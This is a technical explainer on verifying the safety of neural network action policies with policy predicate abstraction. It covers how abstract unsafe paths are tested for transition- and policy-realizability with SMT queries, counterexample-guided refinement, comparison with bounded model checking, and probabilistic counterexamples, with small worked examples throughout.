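# Verifying whether abstract unsafe paths are realizable under neural network policies

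## Background: policies, abstraction and abstract unsafe paths

A policy is a function that picks one action in each state of a system. In planning and robotics, that function is increasingly a trained neural network. Verifying that such a policy is safe means proving that it never leads the system from any of a given set of start states to any of a given set of unsafe states. The proof must cover every start state and runs of any length, and most systems of interest have too many states to check one by one. Verifiers therefore sort the states into groups and analyze the groups. This makes some proofs feasible, but a path from group to group may end in an unsafe group even though no run of the policy follows it. When a verifier finds a path to an unsafe group, it must therefore check whether the policy can actually take it.

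*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step verification. A step-wise tool checks whether the policy picks a bad action anywhere in a given region of states, without checking what happens afterwards. Step-wise tools are more mature. A multi-step method checks whether a run can reach an unsafe state over time, so it must model the environment as well as the network. This takes a lot of computation, so multi-step methods tend to use abstraction. Policy predicate abstraction, which Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues at Saarland University have developed since 2022, is a multi-step method.

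### The system and the policy

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), describe a system by its state variables, action labels and operators. Each variable takes integer values from a bounded interval. A concrete state assigns a value to every variable, so the number of states is finite, though often enormous. An operator has three parts:

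- a label, which names the action the operator belongs to;
- a guard, which is a linear constraint such as x + y ≥ 3, or a Boolean combination of such constraints, and which a state must satisfy for the operator to apply;
- an update, which sets new values for some or all variables as linear expressions of the old values.

An operator that applies in a state leads to exactly one successor state.

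The policy, written π, maps each state to a label. It is computed by a neural network with one input for each state variable. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The output layer has one number per label, and the policy picks the label with the largest. The networks in the experiments are small, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each.

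The policy picks a label, not an operator, and several operators may share a label. This allows an action's effect to depend on the state. In the sliding-tile puzzle of the 2022 experiments, the only labels are left, right, up and down, but each label has a separate operator for each tile, and the guards determine which tile can move. Keeping the labels few also had a practical reason, since the networks had trouble learning when there were many actions. Shared labels can also represent uncertainty about outcomes. In the technical report to the same paper, Vinzent and colleagues pair every operator that moves a tile or a block with another that has the same label, in which the move fails and a cost counter goes up. Both operators apply in the same state, so picking "left" does not determine whether the tile moves.

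The policy π selects only a label in each state, so there may be several applicable operators to choose from. The definition of safety considers the worst case over these choices. A safety property consists of a start condition and an unsafe condition, both built from linear constraints. The policy is unsafe if there is a finite run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ in which s₀ satisfies the start condition, sₙ satisfies the unsafe condition, and each step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ uses some applicable operator with label π(sᵢ). Otherwise, it is safe. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) calls a rule that makes these choices an adversary, and also allows operators with probabilistic outcomes.

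Under this definition, the policy may pick a label none of whose operators apply, which ends the run, so a policy can count as safe because it gets stuck. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) reports an 8-puzzle network that was safe when it could pick any label but unsafe when restricted to applicable ones. A "safe" verdict is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

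### An example with one variable

This example has one variable x, with values from 0 to 11, and two labels, each with one operator. The operator "go" has the guard x ≤ 9 and adds 2 to x. The operator "stop" is always applicable and leaves x unchanged. The network outputs ReLU(x − 3) for go and the constant 1 for stop, and the policy chooses stop in a tie. Runs start with x ≤ 4, and states with x ≥ 8 are unsafe.

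| x | output for go | output for stop | label picked | next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 1 | stop | unchanged |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | stop (tie) | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | go | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | go | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | go | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | go | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | go | 11 |
| 10, 11 | 7, 8 | 1 | go | none, the guard fails |

The policy selects go exactly when x ≥ 5. Every start state has x < 5, so every run stays where it began and the policy is safe. Its safety is not due to runs getting stuck, since stop is applicable in every state. Without the policy, however, two go steps can lead from 4 to 6 and then to 8.

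### Grouping states by predicates

A table is enough for a proof when there are only twelve states. In the 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues also tried the direct method on benchmark tasks, running the policy from every start state and recording every state it reached. This took less than a second on Racetrack, a small task in which a car must not hit a wall, but it ran out of memory on every other task, with a limit of 4 GB. One of those tasks, in which a truck must not cross a bridge while overloaded, has more than 11.7 million start states.

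Graf and Saidi introduced predicate abstraction in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997), where they used a theorem prover to build a graph of abstract states for an arbitrary system. Predicate abstraction starts with a choice of predicates, which here are linear constraints on the variables. An abstract state is the set of all concrete states that agree on every predicate, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ abstract states, however many concrete states there are. An abstract state satisfies the start or unsafe condition if at least one of its concrete states does.

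In ordinary predicate abstraction there is an edge with label l from group A to group B whenever some operator labelled l leads from some state in A to some state in B. The abstraction ignores the policy. Policy predicate abstraction (PPA) adds one requirement: the policy must pick l in that same state of A. An edge of the PPA therefore exists exactly when there is a concrete state s such that

- s lies in A,
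- s satisfies the guard of an operator o labelled l,
- applying o to s gives a state in B, and
- π(s) = l.

Such a state is a witness for the edge. One witness is enough, and the other members of A may behave quite differently.

To find witnesses, the verifier calls a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett and Tinelli, 2018) defines SMT as the problem of determining whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to some logical theory. Here the theory is linear arithmetic, so the solver receives constraints over numbers and either returns values that satisfy all of them or reports that none exist. Graf and Saidi had to use a theorem prover because, as Graf has remarked, SMT solvers did not exist at the time.

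In the example, take x ≥ 8 as the only predicate. There are two groups, {0, …, 7} and {8, …, 11}. The first satisfies the start condition and the second the unsafe condition. To see whether the PPA has a go edge from the first to the second, write x′ for the value after the step, and g and t for the network's outputs for go and stop. The solver then has to satisfy all of the following:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 11 and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 11 (both values lie in the domain)
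- x < 8 (the step begins in the first group)
- x ≤ 9 and x′ = x + 2 (guard and update of go)
- x′ ≥ 8 (the step ends in the second group)
- g = ReLU(x − 3), t = 1 and g > t (the policy picks go)

Only states 6 and 7 satisfy the constraints from both the group and the update, and the policy chooses to go in both states. The edge therefore exists, with 6 and 7 as its witnesses, and the abstraction contains a path from a group with start states to a group of unsafe states. The first group meets the start condition because it contains states 0 to 4, but it has the edge because it contains 6 and 7. The policy is still safe because no run from a start state reaches 6 or 7.

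The technical report expresses "the policy picks l" by requiring the output for l to be strictly larger than every other output. At x = 4 both outputs are 1, so this constraint accepts neither label, although the example policy stops there. The stop edge is still included in this case because states 0 to 3 supply it. In general, however, the strict constraint would miss any edge that the policy takes only in tied states, and a missing edge can invalidate a proof of safety. For a label that wins ties, the constraint therefore has to be "at least as large", here 1 ≥ ReLU(x − 3).

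### What a safe or an unsafe abstraction proves

Replacing each state in an unsafe run s₀, …, sₙ of the policy with its group gives an unsafe path in the abstraction. The first group satisfies the start condition because it contains s₀, and the last satisfies the unsafe condition because it contains sₙ. Each state before sₙ is a witness for the edge from its group to the next, because the policy moves from that state to the next one in the run. So if no unsafe group can be reached from a start group, the policy has no unsafe run and is safe. To check this, the verifier only needs to build the part of the graph it can reach from the start groups.

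An unsafe path in the abstraction does not by itself prove that the policy is unsafe. Each edge on the path has its own witness, but the step from one witness may not lead to the next, and the first witness may not be a start state. The path must therefore be tested to determine whether the policy can realize it.

What the test looks for is a concretization. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, define it as a concrete path whose first state satisfies the start condition, whose states lie one by one in the groups of the abstract path, and whose last state satisfies the unsafe condition. An abstract path that has none is spurious. With a policy in play there are two versions of the question, which the 2026 paper keeps apart:

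- An abstract unsafe path is transition-realizable if it has a concretization in the system when the policy's choices are ignored.
- It is policy-realizable if it has a concretization in which the policy picks the required label at every step.

Every policy-realizable path is transition-realizable, but the converse fails. In the example, the path with a single go step from {0, …, 7} to {8, …, 11} is not even transition-realizable, because go takes a start state to 6 at most. Another path has two go steps, the first staying in {0, …, 7} and the second entering {8, …, 11}. The PPA contains this path because 5 is the witness for the first edge, since it leads to 7, and 6 and 7 are witnesses for the second. The path is transition-realizable, but only by the run 4, 6, 8. The policy stops at 4, so the path is not policy-realizable.

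Only the first kind of failure occurs in ordinary predicate abstraction. The second arises from the policy, as Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann point out in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). The system has the transition that the path needs, but the network does not choose it in the state the run has reached, although it chooses it in the witness, another state in the same group. Ruling out such paths requires predicates that follow the network's decision boundary, which separates the states where it picks the label from those where it does not.

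In the example, that boundary lies between 4 and 5. Adding x ≥ 5 to the predicates changes the groups to {0, …, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {8, …, 11}. The first group's only outgoing edge is a stop edge back to itself, so the unsafe group is unreachable and the abstraction proves the policy safe. An abstraction that ignored the policy could not prove safety with any predicates, because the run 4, 6, 8 is possible without the policy.

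### The refinement loop

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers chose the predicates by hand, each comparing a variable with a constant. The results depended heavily on how many predicates they supplied. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, the abstraction proved every start group safe once it included all predicates except those about move costs. On Racetrack, it proved no start group safe until the predicates distinguished every state, so that each abstract state contained only one concrete state.

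An older answer to the same difficulty is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), introduced for checking hardware and programs. Abstraction was then typically a manual process that took "considerable creativity and insight", as they put it in the journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003). Their idea was to let the spurious paths themselves show where the abstraction is too coarse. In 2023 Vinzent and colleagues carried the loop over to policies:

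1. Build the PPA for the current predicates, as far as it is reachable from the start groups.
2. Search it for an abstract unsafe path. If there is none, report the policy safe and end.
3. Test whether the path is policy-realizable. If it is, report the policy unsafe and end.
4. If the path is spurious, add predicates that address the cause, and go back to step 1.

The 2023 version begins with no predicates, so a single group contains every state. This group satisfies both the start condition and the unsafe condition, so the first abstract unsafe path has length zero. The 2026 version begins with the unsafe condition as its only predicate, as the example did with x ≥ 8.

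The loop always ends, because each refinement separates at least two concrete states that had been in the same group, and with finitely many states this can happen only finitely often. Its running time varies widely. On Blocksworld with four blocks and the smallest network, the loop needed 10 rounds, 19 predicates and under nine seconds to prove the policy safe. For an 8-puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer, it needed 72 rounds, 123 predicates and about eleven hours. The 2023 experiments covered 27 combinations of task and network. The better of the two refinement methods proved 14 policies safe and found a real unsafe run for 6. The other 7 were undecided when the computation reached the limit of twelve hours or 4 GB of memory.

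## The exact test for a single path

To test exactly whether an abstract unsafe path is realizable, a verifier encodes the conditions a matching run must satisfy as constraints and passes them to an SMT solver. Any solution is a run that realizes the path. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the path is spurious.

The constraints that describe the system and the path form the transition query, which has a solution exactly when the path is transition-realizable. Adding the constraints that describe the policy's network gives the policy query, which has a solution exactly when the path is policy-realizable.

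### Why the transition query comes first

The policy query contains every constraint of the transition query, so if the transition query has no solution, the policy query has none either, and the verifier can reject the path without reasoning about the network. This can save a lot of work, because the network adds a choice between two cases for every hidden neuron at every step. In Vinzent and colleagues' 2026 experiments on Transport, the task with the truck and the bridge, path checks involving the policy took almost all of the time spent analyzing counterexamples.

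How often the transition query is enough depends on the task. In their 2023 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues counted the rounds in which a path was spurious because of the policy. This happened in 14 of 72 rounds for the 8-puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer, and in 3 of 10 for the smallest four-block policy. In nearly all the other rounds, the transition query had already ruled the path out. This makes sense for a loop that begins without predicates, since the early rounds must build a basic description of how the system moves. On Transport, by contrast, the policy with 32 neurons per layer was the cause in 20 of 22 rounds.

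Knowing which query failed also helps with the next refinement. The 2023 algorithm runs the transition query on increasingly long prefixes of the path, and the shortest prefix that fails identifies the guard, or the unsafe condition, that no run can meet. The verifier then computes what that condition requires at each earlier step and adds these requirements as predicates. In the one-variable example, a single go step from a start state x ≤ 4 cannot reach x ≥ 8. Before the step, that condition is x + 2 ≥ 8, or x ≥ 6. With x ≥ 6 as a new predicate, the start states lie in the group {0, …, 5}, from which go reaches 7 at most, so the one-step path disappears.

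The same calculation would work for the condition that the policy picks go, but the resulting predicate would contain the network. Vinzent and Hoffmann point out in *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that every such predicate adds another network to the query for an abstract edge, which quickly makes these queries infeasible. When the policy is the cause, they use simple linear predicates instead.

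### Building the transition query

An abstract path consists of groups A₀, …, Aₙ and the operators o₀, …, oₙ₋₁ that connect them. It must specify operators, not just labels, because otherwise each step of the query would need a choice among all the operators with the right label. If operators have random outcomes, as in the 2026 paper, the path also records which outcome occurred at each step.

The solver's unknowns are the values of the state variables at each point of the path. Write sᵢ for the state after i steps. There are n + 1 such states, and each has its own copy of every variable. The transition query has these constraints:

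- every variable stays within its bounds in every state;
- s₀ satisfies the start condition;
- each sᵢ lies in its group Aᵢ, which means that every predicate has the same truth value in sᵢ as in Aᵢ;
- each sᵢ before the last satisfies the guard of oᵢ;
- each sᵢ₊₁ results from applying the update of oᵢ to sᵢ, and variables that the update leaves out keep their values;
- sₙ satisfies the unsafe condition.

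The state s₀ can be in A₀ without being a start state, so the query also needs the start condition. It needs the unsafe condition too, unless that condition is one of the predicates.

Other definitions of safety add further constraints. The 2026 paper follows a run only up to its first unsafe state, so no earlier state on the path may be unsafe. In their 2024 paper, Vinzent and Hoffmann let runs end at goal states, so a run that reaches an unsafe state only after a goal state does not count as unsafe. They add "not a goal state" to every guard and to the unsafe condition, so no state on the path can be a goal state.

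### Adding the network

To follow the path, the policy must pick the label of oᵢ in each state sᵢ before the last. The network's weights stay the same at every step, but its inputs and neuron values change. The encoding therefore repeats all the network's constraints with new variables for each step, so a path with n steps needs n copies of the network. The final state needs no copy because the run ends there.

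Each copy takes the variables of its state sᵢ as inputs. A hidden neuron's weighted sum, z = w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ + b, is a linear constraint on the values a₁, …, aₘ from the layer before. Its output h = ReLU(z) is not linear in z, but it consists of two linear pieces, so the encoding writes it as a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

Once the solver has fixed one case for every neuron, the constraints that define the network's outputs are all linear. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which each neuron can double. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 128 neurons to fix per copy, so a four-step path has 512.

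The last constraint in each copy requires the policy to choose l, the label of oᵢ. The output for l must be larger than the output for every other label, or at least as large where the policy breaks ties in favour of l. If the constraint requires a strictly larger output where a tie would suffice, the verifier may dismiss a real unsafe run as spurious.

If the policy can choose only among applicable labels, this constraint changes to require that, for every other label l′, either the output for l is larger than the output for l′ or no operator labelled l′ applies in sᵢ. Vinzent and Hoffmann give this version for single edges, and the same change applies to each copy in a path query. Each other label adds a choice between two cases at every step.

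### Two go steps, worked through

In the one-variable example, the path with two go steps passes through the groups {0, …, 7}, {0, …, 7} and {8, …, 11}. With xᵢ for the value after i steps, the transition query is:

- x₀, x₁ and x₂ all lie between 0 and 11
- x₀ ≤ 4 (start condition)
- x₀ < 8, x₁ < 8 and x₂ ≥ 8 (groups; the last is also the unsafe condition)
- x₀ ≤ 9 and x₁ ≤ 9 (guards)
- x₁ = x₀ + 2 and x₂ = x₁ + 2 (updates)

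The updates give x₂ = x₀ + 4, so x₂ ≥ 8 requires x₀ ≥ 4. The start condition then leaves only x₀ = 4. The run 4, 6, 8 satisfies the remaining constraints, so the path is transition-realizable.

The policy query adds two copies of the network. The output for stop is always 1 and the policy stops in a tie, so the output for go has to be strictly larger than 1. For i = 0 and i = 1, the new constraints are:

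- zᵢ = xᵢ − 3
- (zᵢ ≥ 0 and hᵢ = zᵢ) or (zᵢ < 0 and hᵢ = 0)
- hᵢ > 1

At x₀ = 4, z₀ and h₀ are both 1, which violates h₀ > 1. The second copy's constraint would be satisfied, because the policy picks go in state 6, but the run never reaches that state. No other start state satisfies the transition query, so the policy query has no solution and the path is spurious.

Suppose runs may also start at 5. The transition query then has two solutions, x₀ = 4 and x₀ = 5. The policy still stops at 4, but at 5, h₀ = 2 and the policy picks go, which leads to 7. At 7, h₁ = 4 and the policy picks go again, which leads to 9. The run 5, 7, 9 realizes the path and proves the policy unsafe.

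### One run for each start state

In both versions of the example, the choice of x₀ determined everything else. This holds for every path of this kind. An operator that applies in a state leads to exactly one successor, so once the path has fixed the operators, s₀ determines s₁, which determines s₂, and so on. The values of the neurons follow from the states. Each start state therefore gives at most one run along the path, and none if a guard fails on the way. For two go steps from the start states 0 to 5, the runs are:

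| start state | run | ends at x ≥ 8? | policy's picks in the first two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4 | no | stop, stop |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | no | stop, stop |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | no | stop, stop |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | no | stop, go |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8 | yes | stop, go |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9 | yes | go, go |

The solver is in effect searching only over start states, even though the policy query may have thousands of variables. Each path has a set of start states from which the policy realizes it, and the path is policy-realizable exactly when this set is not empty. For the two go steps, the set is {5} if runs may start at 5 and empty otherwise.

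A program can test a single start state without a solver by applying the operators in order, running the network in each state and comparing its output with the label on the path. The technical report by Vinzent and colleagues gives the number of start states, in a compact description, as 202 for the task with six blocks, 4,139 for eight blocks and 4,900 for the 8-puzzle. With only thousands of start states, a program could try them all for a given path. Transport has millions, so this would take far more work, and the number of start states can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

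Trying every start state is this simple only because the path fixes the operators. Without a path, one start state can have many runs, since several operators may share the label the policy picks. This helps explain why following every run directly failed even on tasks with a few thousand start states.

### Leaving out the intermediate groups

The 2023 algorithm of Vinzent and colleagues uses a looser query, which includes the first group A₀ and the sequence of operators but not the groups A₁ to Aₙ. A run qualifies if it begins at a start state in A₀, can take all the operators in order and ends in an unsafe state, whichever groups it passes through.

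Including the groups in the query changes the result for three go steps when runs may start at 5. One abstract path stays in {0, …, 7} for the first two steps and enters {8, …, 11} with the third. With the groups, x₀ + 4 must be at most 7 and x₀ + 6 must be at least 8, so x₀ is 2 or 3. The policy stops in both states, so the path is spurious. Without the groups, x₀ = 5 is also allowed. The policy picks go at 5, 7 and 9, which gives the run 5, 7, 9, 11. The verdict "unsafe" is correct because this is a real run of the policy that reaches an unsafe state, although it does so after two steps and therefore does not match the abstract path.

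A solution to the looser query still proves that the policy is unsafe, even if it realizes a different abstract path with the same operators. If there is no solution, then no abstract path that starts in A₀ and uses these operators is realizable, which is a stronger result than the full query would give. One refinement can then rule out several abstract paths at once.

The query has to keep the constraint that the start state lies in the path's first group, A₀. Vinzent and Hoffmann note that without it, the loop would not be guaranteed to reach a verdict. That guarantee depends on every round separating two states that were in the same group. In the main case, these are the start state of the failed run and the witness for the path's first edge, which both lie in A₀ before the refinement. A start state from another group would already be separate from that witness, so the refinement might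 not separate anything new.

In the probabilistic setting, the 2026 definition of realizability keeps all the groups. An abstract counterexample in this setting includes an adversary that chooses an operator for each group. If a run deviates from the path into a different group, the operator applied may therefore differ from the one on the path.

### How the path query differs from the query for one edge

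The verifier builds the abstraction using single-edge queries, which are much smaller. Each involves only two states and one copy of the network, so it resembles the step-wise verification that Marzari and colleagues describe.

The edge queries for an n-step path each have their own variables for the state before and after the step. If every query has a solution, the abstraction contains the path. The verifier combines these queries into the policy query by adding the start and unsafe conditions and n − 1 sets of equations that set the state after each step equal to the state before the next. The network constraints stay the same, but the solver can handle separate edge queries one at a time, while the equations require it to solve for all n copies of the network together.

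These equations have a solution for the two go steps, because 5, the witness for the first edge, leads to 7, a witness for the second. Only the start condition x ≤ 4 makes the path unrealizable.

Another advantage of edge queries is that their results can be reused after a refinement. If the policy cannot get from group A to group B in one step, it cannot get from any part of A to any part of B, so the 2023 implementation skips those queries. It also keeps an old witness as long as the witness is still in the source group and its successor is still in the target group.

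### How it differs from bounded model checking

Bounded model checking also needs a copy of the network for each step, but the solver searches for any unsafe run of a chosen length instead of starting from an abstract path. The verifier then increases the length. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a tool for verifying learned policies, gives the condition for depth k: whenever x₀ is a start state and each state leads to the next, the network's outputs must have the desired property in all k states. Because the property concerns the outputs, the last state needs a copy of the network too.

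For the same number of steps, a path query is more restricted than a bounded model checking query. The path fixes the operator at each step, whereas a system with m operators has up to mⁿ operator sequences of length n. The groups also narrow the inputs to each copy of the network. Vinzent and Hoffmann note that their bounded model checking queries are also harder because the copies of the network are not tied to a particular label. However, a negative result from such a query covers every run of the given length rather than only one path.

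The 2022 experiments show how quickly additional copies slow the check. Within twelve hours, the bounded model checker of Vinzent and colleagues reached runs of 6, 5 and 4 steps on the six-block task, for networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer respectively. On the 8-puzzle with policies that ignored move costs, it reached 7 and 3 steps with the two smaller networks and did not reach even one step with the largest. Even a single copy can take hours. On Transport, finding a one-step unsafe run took 57 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and more than five and a half hours with 32.

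Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) warn in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating the network can make the running time grow exponentially. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, combines bounded model checking with k-induction, which can prove properties of runs of any length. To prove that a policy always eventually does something desirable, the solver searches for k successive states, starting from any state and not just an initial one, in which the policy fails to do it. If no such sequence exists, the property holds.

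Amir and colleagues applied this to Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Its network has one hidden layer of 48 neurons. They proved within seconds, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if conditions stay excellent. Proving that it eventually lowers the rate if conditions stay poor required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. The two properties also differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the extra copies may not account for the whole difference in time.

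Bounded model checking is still a strong method when an unsafe run is short. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues compared their refinement loop with an existing verification tool's bounded model checker. The model checker found a two-step unsafe run in an 8-puzzle policy in 16.5 seconds, while the loop took 280.5. It found one in an eight-block policy in 11.1 seconds, while the loop took 169.2. But the loop was far faster on Transport, where one step was enough. For the smallest Transport network, the loop took 1.3 seconds and the model checker took 245.7.

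## From one path to a set of paths

The tests described so far assume that every operator has exactly one outcome, so a single realizable unsafe path is enough to prove a policy unsafe. In many tasks, however, outcomes are random, and an unsafe run may be possible but very unlikely. In their earlier experiments, Vinzent and colleagues treated random outcomes as worst-case choices, so a policy that fails once in a million runs counts as unsafe, just like one that always fails. Their 2026 method lets the user permit some probability of failure, so a single unsafe path may no longer be enough for a counterexample.

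An operator now has a label, a guard and a list of possible updates whose probabilities add up to 1. In each step, the policy picks a label, the adversary picks an operator with that label, and one of the operator's updates is sampled according to these probabilities. The safety property also includes a number p, the permitted unsafety probability. The policy is unsafe if, for some adversary and some start state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is greater than p.

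If p = 0, one path is still enough, since any path that can happen has a probability above 0. For larger p, one path is usually not enough. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of all the outcomes along it, so long paths tend to be improbable. The verifier has to add up the probabilities of many paths and check that they can all belong to the same counterexample.

### An example with three unsafe paths

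This example has two variables, x with the values 0 and 1, and y with values from 0 to 5. Runs start with y = 0 and either value of x, so there are two start states, named 0 and 1 after their value of x. States with y = 5 are unsafe, and p is 0.4. There are three operators, none of which changes x:

- "draw" has the label go and applies if y = 0. It sets y to 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.37.
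- "push" also has the label go. It applies if y = 1 and x = 0, if y = 2 and x = 1, or if y = 3. It sets y to 5.
- "wait" has the label stop, always applies and changes nothing.

The network outputs 1 for go and ReLU(2y − 4x − 4) for stop.

Suppose the predicates distinguish all values of y but say nothing about x. There are then six groups, one for each value of y, with two states in each. The abstraction contains three unsafe paths, each consisting of a draw and a push:

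| path | value of y after the draw | probability | start states that allow it, ignoring the policy | start states that allow it under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The guard of push rules out A from start state 1 and B from start state 0. Only the policy rules out C from start state 0. After the draw, the run is at x = 0 and y = 3, where the output for stop is 2, so the policy picks stop. At x = 1 and y = 3, the output for stop is 0, and the policy picks go.

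### A counterexample is an adversary and a start group

With random outcomes, an edge of the abstraction becomes a transition from one group to several, one for each update of the operator. The transition still needs a witness, which must now be a single state from which every update leads to the group listed for it. The transition also records which group each update leads to, even if two updates lead to the same group.

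A group can have several abstract transitions because the policy picked a label that several applicable operators share, or because the group contains states that behave differently. For example, the group with y = 3 has a push transition because of the state with x = 1 and a wait transition because of the state with x = 0. In both cases, an abstract adversary selects one transition for each group. In the example, it selects push wherever it can because this makes unsafe states more likely.

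The adversary has to be part of the counterexample because the probabilities of paths that need different choices cannot be added together. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with a limit of 0.75. The two most probable unsafe paths, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, begin with different actions in the same state. No adversary gives both paths these probabilities, so they cannot be combined to reach 0.9. A search that does not fix the adversary in advance has to sort the paths by the choices they need, and in this example it goes through eight paths before three compatible ones reach 0.76. If the adversary always takes the first path's action, the three most probable paths give 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.78.

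The verifier therefore chooses the adversary first. It computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe group over all abstract adversaries and abstract start groups. If this maximum is at most p, the policy is safe, because the abstraction includes everything the policy can do. If it is greater than p, the adversary and start group that achieve it form the abstract counterexample. The verifier only needs to consider adversaries that always make the same choice in the same group, because one of them always achieves the maximum. In the example, the maximum is 0.22 + 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.63.

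*Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) checks whether the counterexample is realizable by translating the abstract adversary into a concrete one. In each concrete state, the concrete adversary takes the operator that the abstract one selected for the state's group. The run stops if the operator's guard fails in that state or if its updates lead to groups other than those listed in the abstract transition. The counterexample is realizable if, from some start state in the start group, the concrete adversary reaches unsafe states with a probability greater than p. With a policy, the run also stops wherever the policy picks a label different from the operator's.

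### Why finitely many paths are enough

An adversary can lead the system through loops, and each additional round of a loop gives another path, so the counterexample may have infinitely many unsafe paths. The verifier can only test finitely many, but *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) proved that some finite set of these paths always has a total probability above p.

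The proof uses only the definition of a limit. Every path ends at its first unsafe state, so no path is the beginning of another, and the verifier can add their probabilities. Let L be the total probability of all unsafe paths, and suppose L > p. As the verifier adds one path after another, the sum approaches L. Eventually the sum is closer to L than p is, so it exceeds p.

Suppose a system stays in its first state with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to an unsafe state. Its unsafe paths have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first n add up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If the limit is 0.9, the first four paths are enough to exceed it, with a sum of 0.9375.

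The result depends on the property having the form "at most p". The same system violates "less than 1" because it reaches the unsafe state with probability exactly 1, but no finite set of its paths is enough to prove the violation. Policy predicate abstraction avoids the problem because it counts a policy as unsafe only if the probability is strictly greater than p.

A finite set of paths can still be enormous. For a protocol in which the computers in a network elect a leader at random, Han and colleagues found that the number of paths grows doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters. Adding paths in order of decreasing probability, and stopping as soon as the sum exceeds p, keeps the set as small as possible, because no set of n paths has a higher total probability than the n most probable ones.

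Han and colleagues find the paths in this order by searching for shortest paths in a graph. They give a step with probability q the length −log q. Probabilities multiply along a path and these lengths add, so the most probable path is the shortest one. The number of paths needed is not known in advance, so the verifier uses a k-shortest-paths algorithm that can produce further paths one at a time. Ábrahám and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.4, in which the most probable paths have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The search can stop after the first three, because their total probability of 0.4375 exceeds the limit.

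In the example with A, B and C, this procedure would stop after two paths, because A and B add up to 0.43. If the abstraction were the real system, the search could end there. But A is only possible from start state 0 and B only from start state 1, so no single start state allows both.

### The realizable probability of a set

A path fixes the operator and the update at every step, so each start state still gives at most one run along it. Each path therefore has a set of start states from which it is realizable, and paths can be counted together only for start states that belong to all of their sets.

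Let U be a finite set of unsafe paths that belong to the same abstract counterexample. For a start state s, write U(s) for the paths in U that have a concretization beginning at s when the policy's choices are ignored. Write U_π(s) for those that have one in which the policy picks the required label at every step. The realizable probability of U is

R(U) = max over s of the sum of Pr(σ) for all σ in U(s)

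without the policy, and

R_π(U) = max over s of the sum of Pr(σ) for all σ in U_π(s)

with it. In both formulas, s ranges over the concrete start states in the counterexample's start group. Pr(σ) is the probability of the path σ, which is the same for all its concretizations, because the probabilities belong to the updates and do not depend on the state.

The formula adds probabilities for a single start state, since a run from that state can follow at most one of the paths. It takes a maximum over start states because each run has only one start state and the policy must stay below the limit from each of them. For the three paths the values are:

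| start state | paths realizable ignoring the policy | sum | paths realizable under the policy | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, C | 0.42 | A | 0.22 |
| 1 | B, C | 0.41 | B, C | 0.41 |

So the maximum without the policy is R(U) = 0.42, from start state 0, and the maximum under the policy is R_π(U) = 0.41, from a different start state, 1. Both are well below the abstract total of 0.63, but the policy is still unsafe because 0.41 is greater than 0.4.

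R_π(U) is at most R(U), since the policy can only remove paths, and R(U) is at most the sum of the probabilities of all paths in U. If R_π(U) is greater than p for some U, the counterexample is realizable. Otherwise, U may be too small.

### Four sources of spuriousness

An abstract path can be spurious because of the system's transitions or because of the policy. The same two causes can make a whole set fail, even if every path in it is realizable by itself. Vinzent and colleagues therefore distinguish four sources of spuriousness. Small changes to the example produce each of them:

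| what fails | cause | condition | change to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| one path | transitions | no run from a start state follows the path, even ignoring the policy | B, if runs can only start at x = 0 |
| one path | policy | some run follows the path, but the policy picks a different label somewhere on every such run | C, if runs can only start at x = 0 |
| the set | transitions | every path is transition-realizable, but no start state allows enough of them together | p = 0.5, since R(U) is only 0.42 |
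| the set | policy | every path is policy-realizable and R(U) > p, but R_π(U) ≤ p | p = 0.415, since R_π(U) is only 0.41 |

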